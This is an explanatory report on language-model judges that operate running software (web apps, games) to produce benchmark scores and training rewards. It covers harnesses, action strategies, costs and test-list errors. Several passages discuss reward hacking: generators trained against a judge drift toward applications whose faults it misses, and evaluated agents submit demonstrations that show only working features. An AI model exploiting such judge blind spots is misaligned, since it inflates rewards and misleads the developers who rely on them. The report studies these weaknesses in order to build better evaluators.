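# Language-model judges that operate running software to produce rewards

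## What an interactive judge is and what static scoring misses

An interactive judge is an evaluator, built from one or more language models, that operates running software by clicking and typing, then scores it based on what happens. Developers of AI models use such judges to grade programs that other models have written, and some use the grade as a reward in training. A static judge is a language model that receives only fixed material, such as source code or a screenshot.

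A hypothetical example shows the difference. A user asks a coding model for a to-do application, and the model delivers a page with a text box, a Save button and a list. Typing "buy milk" and clicking Save adds the item to the list and shows a green "Item saved" message. After a reload, the list is empty because the program saves it in the browser's storage under "todos" but looks for it under "todo-items" when the page loads.

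A unit test is a short program that runs one part of the code and compares the result with an expected value. A test that calls the save function will pass if it only checks that the list has grown by one or that something was written to storage. Only a test that saves an item, reloads the page and counts the items again would fail, and someone has to think to write it.

A judge reading the code finds a save function and a load function, each with a storage call. It may well notice that the names don't match, but it has to work out the effect by reasoning, perhaps across several files, whereas running the software in a browser would show it in a second.

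A judge given a screenshot sees a tidy page with an empty list or, if the screenshot was taken after a save, one item and a success message. Both are consistent with a working application.

An interactive judge can type an item, click Save, reload the page and find the list empty. If it stops at the green message confirming the save, it will return a false pass, the verdict that a broken feature works. The judge needs access to the running application and must also try the action that exposes the fault.

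According to *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), code inspection cannot reliably verify features such as form validation, routing between pages and stateful interactions, because their correctness depends on behaviour at run time. A screenshot captures one state of one page, so it misses menus, dialogs and anything else that appears only after a user acts.

Generated software often has faults of this kind. *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents extend a web application over a series of requests, classifies them as "state sync" failures, in which the application accepts an action but does not update its state or other views. The weakest of the four models whose failures it classified often gave each page its own copy of the data, so records added under one request never reached pages built later.

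*VISTA* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 coding systems complete design files and then probed each control in the resulting applications. On the web, 13 of the 14 scored lower on whether controls worked than on whether they matched the design in position and type, with means of 0.543 and 0.642 on a scale from 0 to 1. In an audit of 12 systems, 90.1 percent of deliveries had at least one control that did not respond to its probe. That figure overstates the problem, because a single mistaken probe can make a delivery count as failing. The ten web designs contain 3,253 annotated components in total, and the probes agreed with human inspectors in only 88 percent of cases. The gap between the placement and behaviour scores is better evidence, although the two scores measure different things and may not be directly comparable.

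A page's appearance is a poor guide to whether it works. *WebRISE* (2026) turns each task's requirements into a graph of the states a page must be able to reach and the transitions between them. Pages that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B built from Markdown specifications scored 80.8 for visual quality but completed only 15.5 percent of the required transitions. *WebRISE* also planted 25 state faults in pages known to work. Checks derived from the graph caught 16. Checkpoint-style criteria, which ask whether an individual action brought its expected result, caught 8 under a broad reading and 1 under a strict one. The sample is small, and the comparison comes from the same paper that introduced the graph, but the result fits the to-do example, where the green message satisfies a check on the click and only a check on the later state reveals the loss.

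### How a score changes a model

In reinforcement learning, the generator (the model that writes the software) makes several attempts at the same request, without correct answers to copy. Each complete attempt, here one generated application, is called a rollout. A scoring system gives each rollout a number, the reward, and the training program adjusts the generator to make attempts like the higher-scoring ones more likely.

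The training program needs a standard for "better". Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical problems, takes it from the other rollouts for the same prompt. Each rollout with reward r receives an advantage A:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

The mean and standard deviation are calculated from the rewards of the whole group. A positive advantage raises the probability of every token (a fragment of text or code) in the rollout, and a negative one lowers it. A clipping rule limits how much a single update can gain by shifting a token's probability, and a penalty term keeps the model close to a reference copy.

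The older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), typically needs a second model of about the generator's size to estimate the expected reward. GRPO replaces that model with the group average but needs more samples. *DeepSeekMath* drew 64 outputs per question. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that GRPO needs these samples because the advantage depends entirely on how a completion compares with the others in its group.

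Suppose the generator produces four versions of the to-do application. Only the first keeps its items after a reload, and only the second looks polished. The rewards below are invented, and the advantages come from applying the formula to them with the population standard deviation.

| Rollout | Items survive a reload | Reward from screenshot judge | Advantage | Reward from interactive judge | Advantage |
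|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, plain | Yes | 0.6 | −0.58 | 1 | +1.73 |
| 2, polished | No | 0.9 | +1.73 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 3, plain | No | 0.6 | −0.58 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 4, plain | No | 0.6 | −0.58 | 0 | −0.58 |

With the screenshot judge, training pushes the generator away from the only application that works. The push is as strong as with the interactive judge, even though the rewards differ by 0.3 instead of 1, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. A slight preference for nice colours therefore gets full weight whenever nothing else separates the rollouts' scores. If a code-reading judge gave all four the same passing score, every reward would equal the mean and the generator would learn nothing from the prompt.

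The advantage also applies to the whole rollout, so in the screenshot column, the mismatched storage name in rollout 2 becomes more probable along with the colours. According to the Qwen Team, when unit tests are used as rewards, a false pass reinforces incorrect behaviour, and a false fail, which marks a working feature as broken, penalises correct behaviour.

The reward often comes from a reward model or a rubric. A reward model is trained, usually on human choices between pairs of outputs, to give higher scores to outputs people would prefer. A rubric is a list of separately checkable criteria, such as "an added item is still there after a reload", and the score depends on which criteria the judge marks as met. The Qwen Team's rubrics for web development average 25.9 items, of which 37.7 percent concern function; the rest cover content, visual quality, layout, user experience and technical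 quality. Even a good rubric doesn't supply the evidence needed to check its criteria, so a static judge may still have to guess from the source code whether an added item is there after a reload.

### From reading answers to operating products

Language models used as judges first graded text. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had them grade chat assistants by comparing two answers, scoring a single answer, or scoring an answer against a reference solution. GPT-4, the strongest judge they tried, agreed with human votes more than 80 percent of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other.

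They also found that such judges tended to favour whichever answer came first. When the researchers padded 23 answers with reworded copies of the answers' own lists, two of the three judge models preferred the padded version in 91.3 percent of cases. GPT-4 accepted wrong answers to mathematics questions in 14 of 20 trials. It could do so even on problems it was able to solve, because the answer it was judging misled it. Giving it a reference solution reduced the failures to 3 of 20.

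Those figures describe models that are long out of date. The setting still matters, because the judge of a chat answer reads everything the user will get, whereas the judge of a software project has to find the relevant files among many.

Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Agent-as-a-Judge*, built a judge that mapped a project's files, found and read the ones relevant to a requirement, retrieved passages from the coding agent's log, and then decided whether the requirement was met. They tested it on three coding agents' attempts at 55 AI development tasks with 365 requirements in total. The judge matched the consensus of three human experts on 84 to 92 percent of requirements, depending on the coding agent and on whether the judge had its log. A plain language-model judge matched on 60 to 84 percent. The plain judge's upper figure overstates its ability because it comes from a coding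 agent that met few requirements, so a judge that nearly always answered "no" was nearly always right.

Access to more evidence improved the judge's agreement. On one coding agent's work, agreement rose from 65.0 percent with the judge's question-answering component alone to 90.4 percent once it could also map, read and locate files. Giving the judge a memory of its earlier verdicts made it worse, because one mistake led to others.

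All of this evidence was still static material for a judge to read. That is enough for one of the tasks, which asks for images of a certain resolution in a certain folder, but a judge has to reload the running software to see whether a list is still there afterward.

*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) formally distinguishes judges that work from fixed material from active judges. A judge with fixed material computes a verdict ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the object under judgement and C is the context supplied with it. An active judge instead runs a loop in which it chooses an action based on its findings so far, receives an observation and updates its findings. It gives a verdict when the loop ends. If the deciding fact is in neither x nor C, using a stronger model as J can only improve the guess. The definition of an active judge is broad enough to cover one that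 looks up a medical guideline as well as one that probes a user interface.

*Interaction-as-a-Judge* (Chi, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) treats operating the product as a step beyond inspecting its files. In the paper's standard setup, a computer-use agent, which is a model that operates software through mouse and keyboard actions, uses the application. A harness launches the application in isolation, carries out the agent's actions and returns screenshots. A judge model reads the interaction trace, which is the recorded sequence of observations, actions and any stated reasoning, usually together with the source code. The agent and the judge can be the same model or two different ones. In this report, "interactive judge" means the whole system.

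The measured benefit of interaction is moderate so far. Adding it raised agreement with human preferences from 65.6 to at most 69.1 percent and accuracy in verifying requirements from 77.0 to 81.6 percent. In *WebDevJudge* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), however, the interactive judge did not beat the best static ones.

Interactive judges also make mistakes. *You Don't Know Until You Click* (Bian, Lin et al., 2025) describes a test that expected a details page to open from an article's title. The application opened it from a "read more" link instead, so the judge marked a working feature as broken. In another case, the judge hallucinated when it had to check whether a playlist held between 10 and 15 songs.

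### What the judge checks, and what its verdict is for

The examples so far concern software that a model wrote. A judge can use the same tools to check a task that an agent carried out in existing software, such as sending a message or changing an account setting. In that case, the judge assumes the application works and checks whether it is now in the state the user asked for.

*Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (2026) describes an agent that tried to click a Send button, but the operating system routed the click to the agent's own overlay window and the message was never sent. A log of the agent's actions would contain a click at the right coordinates, so a static judge reading it could reasonably pass the task. A judge that opened the mail program and looked for the message would find that it had not been sent. You et al. point out more generally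 that the written record of an agent's work often omits files, database records and the state of the interface.

A judge also needs more restraint when checking a completed task than when testing newly generated software. It can fill, empty and break a new to-do list app without doing harm, but a careless check in someone's mailbox can change the state it was meant to verify.

Either kind of verdict can serve as a benchmark score or as a training reward. In a benchmark, an evaluator runs the judge on finished models, so the judge's mistakes may distort the ranking but don't change the models. In training, each verdict changes the generator, which then writes the next applications for the same judge to score. This can steadily push the generator towards applications whose flaws the judge misses. The Qwen Team regards every verifier as a proxy for human intent and argues that optimisation widens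 the gap between the two, leading to reward hacking, where the measured reward rises without the result it was meant to measure. High agreement with human graders is therefore weaker support for using a judge as a reward than as a benchmark, because researchers usually measure agreement on applications whose generators never trained against that judge.

The two roles also allow very different amounts of time and computation per verdict. A benchmark of a few hundred applications can use a slow, careful agent, whereas training needs a verdict on every rollout. Chi and colleagues got their best evaluation results from an agent that looked at the screen before each action. To train a generator on 14,000 prompts, they switched to randomly chosen actions, which need no model, and left games out of the training set because acting at random is a poor way to play them.

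## How the judge operates an application

Before an interactive judge scores an application, the harness starts the application, carries out the actions the judge chooses and records what happens. The harness's settings limit which faults the judge can find.

### One session, from source code to trace

The generator delivers source code, which a browser often can't open directly. Chi and colleagues evaluated websites written with React, a library for building interfaces. A build tool has to turn React source files into pages and scripts that a browser can load, and a missing file or a syntax error can end the session at this step. When they trained a generator, they handled four kinds of failure separately from the ordinary score: the generator submits no build, the build fails, the environment crashes, or the page doesn't render.

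If the build succeeds, the harness serves the application inside a sandbox, an environment cut off from the rest of the machine. Nobody has reviewed the generated code, so it shouldn't have access to the training system. The sandbox also prevents rollouts from affecting each other. If two versions of the to-do application shared one browser's storage, a version that saves nothing could display "buy milk" because the other had stored it.

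To compare two websites, Chi and colleagues open each one in its own Chromium browser context, which is roughly a fresh browser profile. The harness controls the browser through Playwright, a library that lets a program click, type and take screenshots. Each website runs in an iframe (a page embedded in another page) with a visible area of 1280 × 800 pixels.

The computer-use agent then receives its first observation, which contains a screenshot, the viewport size, the cursor position, any keys it is holding down and the status of the last action. It also has the user's original request. It replies with one action and one sentence of reasoning. To click Save, it gives the button's position in pixels, measured from the top-left corner of the iframe.

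The agent can click, double-click, drag, move the mouse, press or release the mouse button, type a sequence of keys, hold a key, wait, request a new screenshot or end the session. Its instructions forbid it from reading files, running shell commands or searching the web, so it examines the application only through the interface. The harness carries out the agent's action, takes another screenshot, adds both to the interaction trace and prompts the agent for the next action.

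The session ends when the agent reports that it has nothing left to try, or after 30 steps. If the agent stops responding without reporting this, the harness restarts it with a new prompt and the same goal.

A step is one call to one of these tools, however many key presses it contains. Typing "buy milk" and pressing Enter counts as one step, even though it takes nine key presses. A click, which consists of a press and a release, is also one step, and so is a request for a new screenshot.

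The choice of tools matters as much as their number. The list above has no command for reloading the page, and the to-do application reads its storage only when the page loads. An agent limited to these tools could add items for all 30 steps and never see that the to-do list is empty after a reload, unless some keyboard shortcut happened to reload the page. If the judge is meant to catch lost data, the harness has to give it a way to reload.

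### The session as a formal process

Chi and colleagues model the session as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard description of an agent acting in an environment that it can see only in part. The environment is

E = (S, A, Ω, f)

where S is the set of states the application can be in, A the set of actions, Ω the set of possible observations, and f the transition function, which takes a state and an action and gives the next state:

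s(t+1) = f(s(t), a(t))

In the to-do application, the state includes the browser's storage, which holds the new item under "todos". The observation after clicking Save is a picture of a list and a green message. The picture doesn't show the storage, so the agent has to act again to learn anything about it.

A policy π is the rule that picks the actions. Running it in the environment produces the trace

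τ = ((o₀, ρ₀, a₀), (o₁, ρ₁, a₁), …, (o_T, ρ_T, a_T))

where o is an observation, ρ the agent's stated reasoning and a the action at each point. The reasoning can be empty, as it is when a program picks actions at random.

The definition makes f deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same result. For a real application, this holds only if the state includes the clock, the random-number generator and any data on a server. Otherwise, the same 30 clicks can lead to different screens in two sessions. This matters in training because GRPO compares rollouts within a group, and one application can score higher than another only because its session happened to go better.

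### Screenshots, page structure and video

A screenshot shows roughly what a user sees, including overlapping text, a missing image or a button in the wrong place. It leaves out everything below the viewport, and it doesn't show whether a grey button is disabled or whether pressing a certain key does anything.

The Document Object Model (DOM) is the browser's tree of the elements on a page, with their text, types and attributes. It includes elements outside the viewport and identifies disabled buttons as disabled, but it is a poor guide to how the page looks. White text on a white background appears in the DOM like any other text, and a Save button is listed even when a transparent layer covers it and intercepts every click. Many browser games draw their whole scene on a canvas, which the DOM represents as a single element without recording the player, the enemies or the score.

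Chi and colleagues mention the DOM as a common alternative to screenshots, but they give their agents screenshots and don't compare the two. A harness can use both. In their random strategy, a program uses the page's structure to find controls worth clicking, while the record for the judge consists of screenshots.

Video lets the judge see change over time, such as whether a character's legs move as it walks, or whether a dialog fades in or jumps into view. The video is usually a sparse series of images. Chi and colleagues give their reward model a clip of at most 31 screenshots from a session, one from the start and one for each action. The judge misses anything that happens between frames. If frames are half a second apart, a warning that flashes for 200 milliseconds at a random moment has a 40 percent chance of appearing in one. The frames also have no sound.

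Images also take up room in the model's input. The reward model reads at most 32,768 tokens per website. Source code alone reached that limit for 10 percent of websites, while source code with a screenshot and an interaction trace reached it for 57 to 60 percent. When space runs out, the software that prepares the input keeps the images whole and cuts source code.

Images still appear to justify the space they take up, at least for games. In an experiment on 3,327 pairs of games, Chi and colleagues trained reward models on different kinds of evidence and measured how often they agreed with human preferences. Adding the agent's actions and reasoning as text to the source code barely changed agreement (68.6 to 68.7 percent), while adding video frames instead raised it to 70.2 percent. The text may still help in other settings.

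Most of the benefit also came from the first few frames. In a related test without source code, agreement was 64.4 percent with only the first frame, 67.8 percent with the first four and 69.3 percent with all 26. A short session may therefore be enough to judge which of two games people prefer, but it may not be enough to find a particular fault, which might appear only after a long sequence of actions.

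### Stopping the clock in games

Unlike a to-do list, a running game keeps changing while the judge chooses an action. If an obstacle reaches the player's character 1.5 seconds after the game starts and the judge takes four seconds to choose an action, the game ends before the judge can make the character jump. The trace shows a character that never jumped, and the judge can't tell whether the jump is broken or the input came too late.

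The result would also depend on how busy the model's servers were. Two rollouts with identical games could get different rewards because one agent waited longer for the model's answers.

Chi and colleagues avoid this by putting a layer of JavaScript between the game and the browser's clock. The layer controls the timers, the animation frames and the time that the game reads. It pauses the game while the model generates its next action. After an ordinary action, the game's clock advances by 500 milliseconds in small increments, so that animations can run between inputs, and then stops. Key holds and waits advance the clock by the requested time, up to 500 milliseconds per step.

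With 30 steps, the agent sees at most 15 seconds of play, so a boss that appears after two minutes can't be in the trace unless the game offers a quick way to reach it. Two actions per second are also too few for games that depend on fast reactions. Because the clock waits for the browser, a game that stutters on a real computer may look smooth in the recording.

Chi and colleagues say that other web applications run in real time, with a short wait after each action to let the application settle. However, they tell the agent that these applications are paused while it thinks. The difference matters little for a form or a menu, but it could affect a countdown, a live chart or a message that disappears after three seconds.

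### Three ways of choosing actions

In iterative computer use, the agent looks at the screen before every action, so it can close a dialog that covers the Save button or look for a way past a login page. Most computer-use agents normally work this way.

Its main drawback is that every action needs a model call. The agent's errors can also compound. For example, if it misreads a screen at step 5, it may end up in a settings page and spend the next ten steps there. It can also stop too soon, which Chi and colleagues try to prevent by warning it that an unexplored feature is worse than an unused step.

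In one-shot planning, the model plans the whole session in advance. It receives the user's request, the application's source code and one screenshot of the starting page, and writes a list of up to 30 actions. The harness runs them in order without calling the model again. The model has no screenshots of later pages when it plans, so it has to work out from the source code which elements will appear and where.

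To test the to-do application, a planner might write "click at (500, 200), type 'buy milk', click at (760, 200)". The plan works if the text box and the button are where the planner expects them. If the first click opens an unexpected welcome message, the text isn't entered and the final click may land on something else.

The plan depends on the application behaving as the planner predicted from its code, but the judge's task is to find where it behaves differently. A broken button early in the plan can make every later feature look broken. Random elements cause similar trouble because the planner can't know, for example, where a randomly placed enemy will be.

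The Qwen Team nevertheless chose this approach for the judge in *The Verification Horizon* because calling a model at every step is costly and errors accumulate over a long series of decisions.

The strategy that needs the least compute uses no model. Chi and colleagues' program lists the visible, enabled controls on the page, such as links, buttons and text fields, keeps at most 200 of them and picks one at random. It fills text fields with phrases from a small fixed vocabulary. At each step, it has a 12 percent chance of scrolling down instead of using a control. The program reads the page again after each action, so it can use controls that have just appeared.

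Choosing actions at random works well for finding faults that a single action triggers, and badly for faults that require a specific sequence. If one button on a page with 20 controls crashes the application, 30 random clicks have a 79 percent chance of hitting it at least once, ignoring scrolling. If the crash requires three particular clicks in a row, the chance falls to about 0.35 percent. Random choice also can't supply a valid email address or a matching password unless the fixed vocabulary contains one.

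Games are even harder to operate because they often have no listed controls. For games, the program chooses from 12 kinds of input, including clicks at random positions and presses of keys that games often use. If a game starts only when the player clicks a 200 × 50 pixel button, a 30-step session has roughly a 12 percent chance of starting it. In the other sessions, the judge would see only inputs tried on the title screen, over 15 seconds of game time.

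### Scripts and replays

Some evaluations script the actions in advance. One is *ArtifactsBench* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 1,825 tasks for generating web pages, games and other visual software. Its harness opens each result in Chromium through Playwright at 1024 × 768 pixels and takes three screenshots, which according to the paper's main text come before, during and after a scripted interaction. A judge model then reads the screenshots together with the task, the generator's full answer and a checklist.

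On 280 tasks that front-end engineers had also scored, three judge models from 2025 each agreed with the engineers 3 to 4 percentage points more often when they saw three screenshots instead of one. The method doesn't need a model to choose actions, and it treats every application the same way.

It has little chance of finding a fault that depends on a particular sequence of actions, though. For the to-do application, the three images might show an empty list, a filled text box and a saved item, all of which look right. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their screenshots may not fully capture workflows with several steps or behaviour that depends on earlier state. In that discussion, they describe the screenshots as taken at fixed intervals, so whether an image shows the response to an action would depend partly on timing.

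*GameCraft-Bench* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has the coding agent under evaluation supply the actions. The agent builds a game in Godot, an open-source game engine, and submits it with one to ten input traces, which are lists of timed mouse and keyboard events, such as a click at a certain pixel on frame 30. For each trace, the harness starts a fresh copy of the game, replays the events at 30 frames per second in a 1280 × 720 pixel window and records the result. The judge gets two frames per second from at most 20 seconds of each recording, or up to 40 images.

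Luo and colleagues chose replay because games differ so much that an exploring judge would first have to work out how to play each one, and a low score could result from either a bad game or the judge's poor play. A replay gives the game the inputs its developer intended. The game can also offer named scenarios that start in a later state, such as an upgrade screen or a battle that is nearly won. Ten 20-second demonstrations, some starting late in the game, can cover far more than a 30-step session, which contains 15 seconds of play.

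The drawback of replay is that the coding agent under evaluation selects the evidence and has good reason to demonstrate the features that work. A recording that begins in a prepared late-game state doesn't prove that a player could get there from the title screen. The score also depends on whether the agent followed the submission rules, because a game without a valid trace scores zero. Five of the 140 games by the model MiMo-V2.5-Pro scored zero because the agent hadn't submitted any demonstrations, although all five had built successfully. The judge receives only images, so it can't assess the sound in a rhythm game.

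*From Code to Playable Systems* (2026) tests coding agents on building complete games across five engines. An evaluator hidden from the agents accepts a game only after playing it with real inputs. The agents earned most of the points for integration, but their games reached the ending in only 16 percent of runs. Playing a game this way can reveal that it can't be finished, even if it looks fine in a prepared scene.

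### What a session costs

Chi and colleagues trained on batches of 384 prompts, and the generator made eight attempts at each, for 3,072 applications per batch. If each session uses all 30 steps, an iterative agent needs 8 × 30 = 240 model calls per prompt, and one-shot planning needs 8. Before any scoring, a batch therefore takes 92,160 calls with an iterative agent and 3,072 with one-shot planning.

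| Strategy | Calls per session | Calls per prompt | Calls per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative | up to 30 | up to 240 | up to 92,160 |
| One-shot planning | 1 | 8 | 3,072 |
| Random choice | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Over the 35-batch training run, iterative computer use would have required up to 3.2 million calls, compared with about 108,000 for one-shot planning.

The calls require different amounts of computation. A one-shot planner has to read the source code, which had a median length of 1,540 lines in Chi and colleagues' collection of websites, and write the entire plan. An iterative agent writes only one action per call but may have to reread its history. If it looks at every earlier screenshot again before each action, it processes 1 + 2 + … + 30 = 465 images in a 30-action session, although storing earlier computations can avoid much of that work.

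If scoring takes one more model call per application, the totals become 248 and 16 per prompt, so the iterative strategy needs about 16 times as many calls instead of 30.

Time may be a bigger problem than the number of calls, because an iterative agent must see the result of each action before choosing the next. At an assumed four seconds per call, 30 steps take two minutes. A one-shot session would take about 20 seconds, assuming one five-second call and 30 actions at half a second each. Sessions can run in parallel, but only with enough sandboxes and enough capacity to answer all the agents at once. If the training program waits for a complete batch, the slowest session delays the update.

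For their run with random actions, Chi and colleagues used 24 machines with eight graphics processors each for the generator and one additional machine for the reward and the browsers. An iterative agent would also have required running a capable vision model throughout training.

Developers have built sandbox systems large enough for such batches. MiniMax's *M2.1* (2026), the AI company's account of training a coding model, describes infrastructure that can launch more than 5,000 isolated environments within 10 seconds and run tens of thousands at once. MiniMax built it to train on programming tasks in more than ten languages, so environments with a browser and a live application may need more memory. At that launch rate, all 3,072 sandboxes for one of Chi and colleagues' batches would be ready in about six seconds, and an iterative judge would spend most of its two minutes waiting for the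 model.

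## How requirements and interaction traces become a score

A session leaves a trace of screens and actions. To turn the trace into a reward, the judge has to know what the application should do, compare the trace with that, and reduce the result to a number. *You Don't Know Until You Click* writes the process as a chain:

(Q, R) → C → T → S

Here Q is the request, R the generated source code, C the test cases, T the traces from running them, and S the score. A mistake in C affects S even if every click and verdict is right.

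### From a request to a list of tests

Most users write short requests. *WebCraftBench* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) collected 369 real requests for web applications. Their median length was 105 characters, and 63.4 percent didn't fully specify what the user wanted. A judge can't directly check a request like "make me a to-do app", so a model usually expands it into separate tests first.

*You Don't Know Until You Click* introduced AppEvalPilot, a judge that uses a single prompt to turn requirements into tests. The prompt contains the user's requirements, some example tests for a portfolio website, and an instruction to act as a professional test engineer. The language model must write 15 to 20 tests that cover every requirement, check both that components appear and that they work, and don't need a second device. It returns the tests as a list of sentences, such as "Type an item, click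 Save and check that it appears in the list". The prompt contains no source code, so a mistake in the code can't carry over into the tests.

An agent then receives the whole list and the running application. It sees screenshots and the accessibility tree, a text description of the interface that screen readers also use. It has four commands: open an application, run Python code that moves the mouse and presses keys, report a result, and stop. Its instructions are to run every test, and to look through all pages before declaring a feature missing.

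For each test, the agent reports Pass, Fail or Uncertain with a sentence of evidence. A separate prompt turns each report into "Yes", "No" or "Uncertain". "Yes" counts as 1 and the other two as 0, so an application that passes 12 of 16 tests gets 0.75.

The agent's instructions allow it to assume that if one social media link works, similar links work too. This saves time, but a page with one good link and four dead ones could pass.

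RealDevWorld, from the same paper, combines AppEvalPilot with RealDevBench, a set of 194 tasks. Half of the tasks are display websites such as portfolios, 18.6 percent are data analysis, 17.0 percent are games, and 14.4 percent are data dashboards and similar tools. Each task has a short description, a feature list and, where needed, files such as images or datasets. The card-game task lists six features, including a computer opponent, a turn counter and a replay button. Such a list leaves a model much less to infer than a one-line request would.

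The researchers validated AppEvalPilot on applications that Lovable, an AI website builder, produced for 49 tasks. For each project, three testing specialists ran AppEvalPilot's tests by hand, and a senior tester reviewed their results. AppEvalPilot's verdicts were 92 percent accurate, compared with 76 percent for the best of the other agents, and its project scores had a correlation of 0.81 with the specialists' scores. The paper's conclusion gives the accuracy as 87 percent and doesn't explain the difference.

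AppEvalPilot marked 74 percent of the tests as passed, while the specialists marked only 65 percent as passed. If both averages cover the same tests with the same weights, this gap is barely compatible with 92 percent accuracy, because nearly every disagreement would have to be a test that AppEvalPilot passed and the specialists didn't.

The 0.92 also doesn't measure whether the tests were well chosen, because the specialists followed the same list. In a second comparison, the specialists instead designed their own checks, about three to five groups for each feature, and AppEvalPilot's feature scores had a correlation of 0.85 with theirs. That is good evidence for the whole chain, although it comes from 49 applications by one builder, each with a written feature list.

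Tests can also come from users' complaints. Chi and colleagues built a set of requirements for games by having a model read conversations in which people asked an agent to develop a game and then complained about the result. For example, a complaint that the player falls through platforms became the requirement that the player can stand on them. A human annotator checked each requirement. These requirements describe faults that people noticed, but they can be written only after someone has used the application.

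### When the list is wrong

Suppose two rollouts produce versions A and B of the to-do application. Both let the user add, delete and tick off items. Version A also keeps its items after a reload. Version B loses them, but it can sort items by due date, which the user didn't request. The table shows their pass rates under four lists of tests, assuming the judge gets every test right.

| List of tests | Version A | Version B |
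|---|---|---|
| Add, delete, tick off, survive a reload | 4/4 = 1.00 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| Same list without the reload test | 3/3 = 1.00 | 3/3 = 1.00 |
| Full list plus an invented test for sorting by due date | 4/5 = 0.80 | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| No reload test, invented sorting test | 3/4 = 0.75 | 4/4 = 1.00 |

With one mistake in the list of requirements, the two versions get the same score, so comparing them gives GRPO no training signal. With both mistakes, the version that loses data scores higher, and training pushes the generator towards it. The judge can't correct this by operating the software more carefully, because the mistakes are in the list.

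Models often leave out requirements when they write checklists. *WebTestBench* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared checklists that people wrote for 100 generated web applications with checklists from ten models, most of them released in late 2025 or early 2026. The models covered 60 to 66 percent of the human items. They covered roughly 80 percent of the items about plain functions but only 40 to 54 percent of those about constraints, such as the rule that two people can't book the same room at the same time.

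In Kong and colleagues' scoring, an item missing from the checklist has the same effect as a pass, because nobody reports a defect there. Testing the same applications, GPT-5.1 found 33.3 percent of the real defects with its own checklist and 63.4 percent with the human one.

*From Runnable Code to Shippable Applications* (Liang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports better coverage. Its prompt asks a model for one test per distinct behaviour, including behaviour that the request only implies. The model's tests covered 88.9 percent of 647 human-written tests. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Kong and colleagues' annotators looked for unstated constraints and used the application before they settled their lists. Many of the human-written tests that the model missed checked details that the request didn't mention, including confirmation messages and saved updates, so the model's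 tests could easily fail to catch a to-do list that loses its items.

Coverage shows roughly how many requirements a model misses, but not how many it makes up. Liang and colleagues report that their model wrote 23.5 tests per application, compared with an average of 6.4 in the human lists. They attribute the difference to a finer breakdown of the requirements, but their measure would be the same if some of the extra tests checked things no user wanted. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that they can't assess generated tests outside the human checklist. The survey *AI-Driven Test Case Generation from Natural Language Requirements* (2026) found no study with a benchmark for hallucinated test cases or a systematic way to detect them afterwards.

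It isn't always clear whether a requirement is invented. *TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing coding benchmarks, calls a requirement explicit if an auditor can quote the clause of the prompt that states it, and implicit otherwise. Some implicit requirements are ones any reader would infer. For example, most people would expect a to-do list to survive a reload. Others are just choices made in the reference solution, such as sorting the list by due date, and *TestJack* doesn't count a program as wrong for making a different choice.

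A test can also be too strict or too loose about a genuine requirement. The test that failed a details page because it opened from a "read more" link was too strict. In another AppEvalPilot case, the test for a travel blog required only that the page display a map, so the agent passed it without checking that the map worked.

Liu and colleagues guard against bad criteria by having three models draft lists independently. One of the models merges the lists by majority vote, and human experts check the result. The vote should remove most criteria that a single model made up, but it can also remove a good test that only one model thought of. Producing a list this way takes a lot of work, but each request needs only one, and training can reuse it for every rollout of that prompt.

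All of those rollouts should also be scored against the same list. If a model wrote a new list for each application, one version could score higher only because its tests were easier. Applications still differ in layout, so the exact clicks can't be the same. *LiveEvalBench* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) keeps the criteria fixed for each request and lets the evaluator work out the concrete checks after looking at the page. To check that "the user can delete an item", the evaluator might click a bin icon in one version and swipe in another.

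### Working, broken or unverifiable

A test is easier to judge if it specifies what evidence would show whether it passed. *GUITestScape* (2026), a benchmark for agents that look for defects in interfaces, gives each criterion a precondition, a trigger condition and the expected evidence. In that form, the missing test for the to-do application could read as follows.

**Requirement:** An item that the user adds is still in the list after a reload.

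**Precondition:** The application is open in a fresh browser profile, and "buy milk" isn't in the list.

The judge clicks the text box, types "buy milk", clicks Save, takes a screenshot, reloads the page, waits for it to load, and takes another screenshot.

| What the screenshots show | Verdict |
|---|---|
| "buy milk" in the list before and after the reload | Working |
| "buy milk" in the list before the reload but not after it | Broken |
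| "buy milk" not in the list before the reload, or no way to reload | Unverifiable |

For the faulty application, the verdict is "broken", and the two screenshots are the evidence. The precondition matters because generated applications often come with sample data. If "buy milk" is one of the sample items, it will be there after every reload whether or not saving works. The wait also matters. Kong and colleagues found that agents easily mistook slow rendering and delayed updates for faults.

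If the item never appeared in the list, the requirement that saved items survive a reload is unverifiable. Save may be broken, or the agent may have clicked beside the button. The judge should try the click again and, if Save is broken, record that under the separate requirement for saving.

Chi and colleagues let their judge label each requirement as working, broken or unverifiable. Without the third label, a judge that couldn't perform an action has to guess, and a wrong guess becomes a false pass or a false fail. AppEvalPilot offers an "Uncertain" label, but its agent doesn't always use it. In a spelling game, the agent couldn't access the sound but still judged whether the audio played. The agent is also instructed to treat a function as unimplemented if the expected result doesn't appear after an operation, so a missed click becomes a false fail.

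Liang and colleagues' testing agent can answer "pass", "fail" or "partial", and if it runs out of steps, the result is "fail". They tried it on small applications that were either correct or had one planted defect. The agent was right in all 20 checks of broken applications but in only 15 of 20 checks of correct ones. In three of the five false fails, it couldn't find a control that was there, so an "unverifiable" label would have fitted. For example, a calculator had a button marked "+", but the agent looked for the text "Add".

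The problem was worse with a weaker tester. When Qwen3.5-397B-A17B tested applications it had written, 56.2 percent of the test runs ended in "fail". When Claude Sonnet 4.6 tested applications written by the same Qwen model, 21.3 percent did. The applications weren't identical, because each tester's feedback changed what the developer wrote next. But the logs show the Qwen tester identifying a control, addressing it incorrectly and reporting the failure as a fault in the application.

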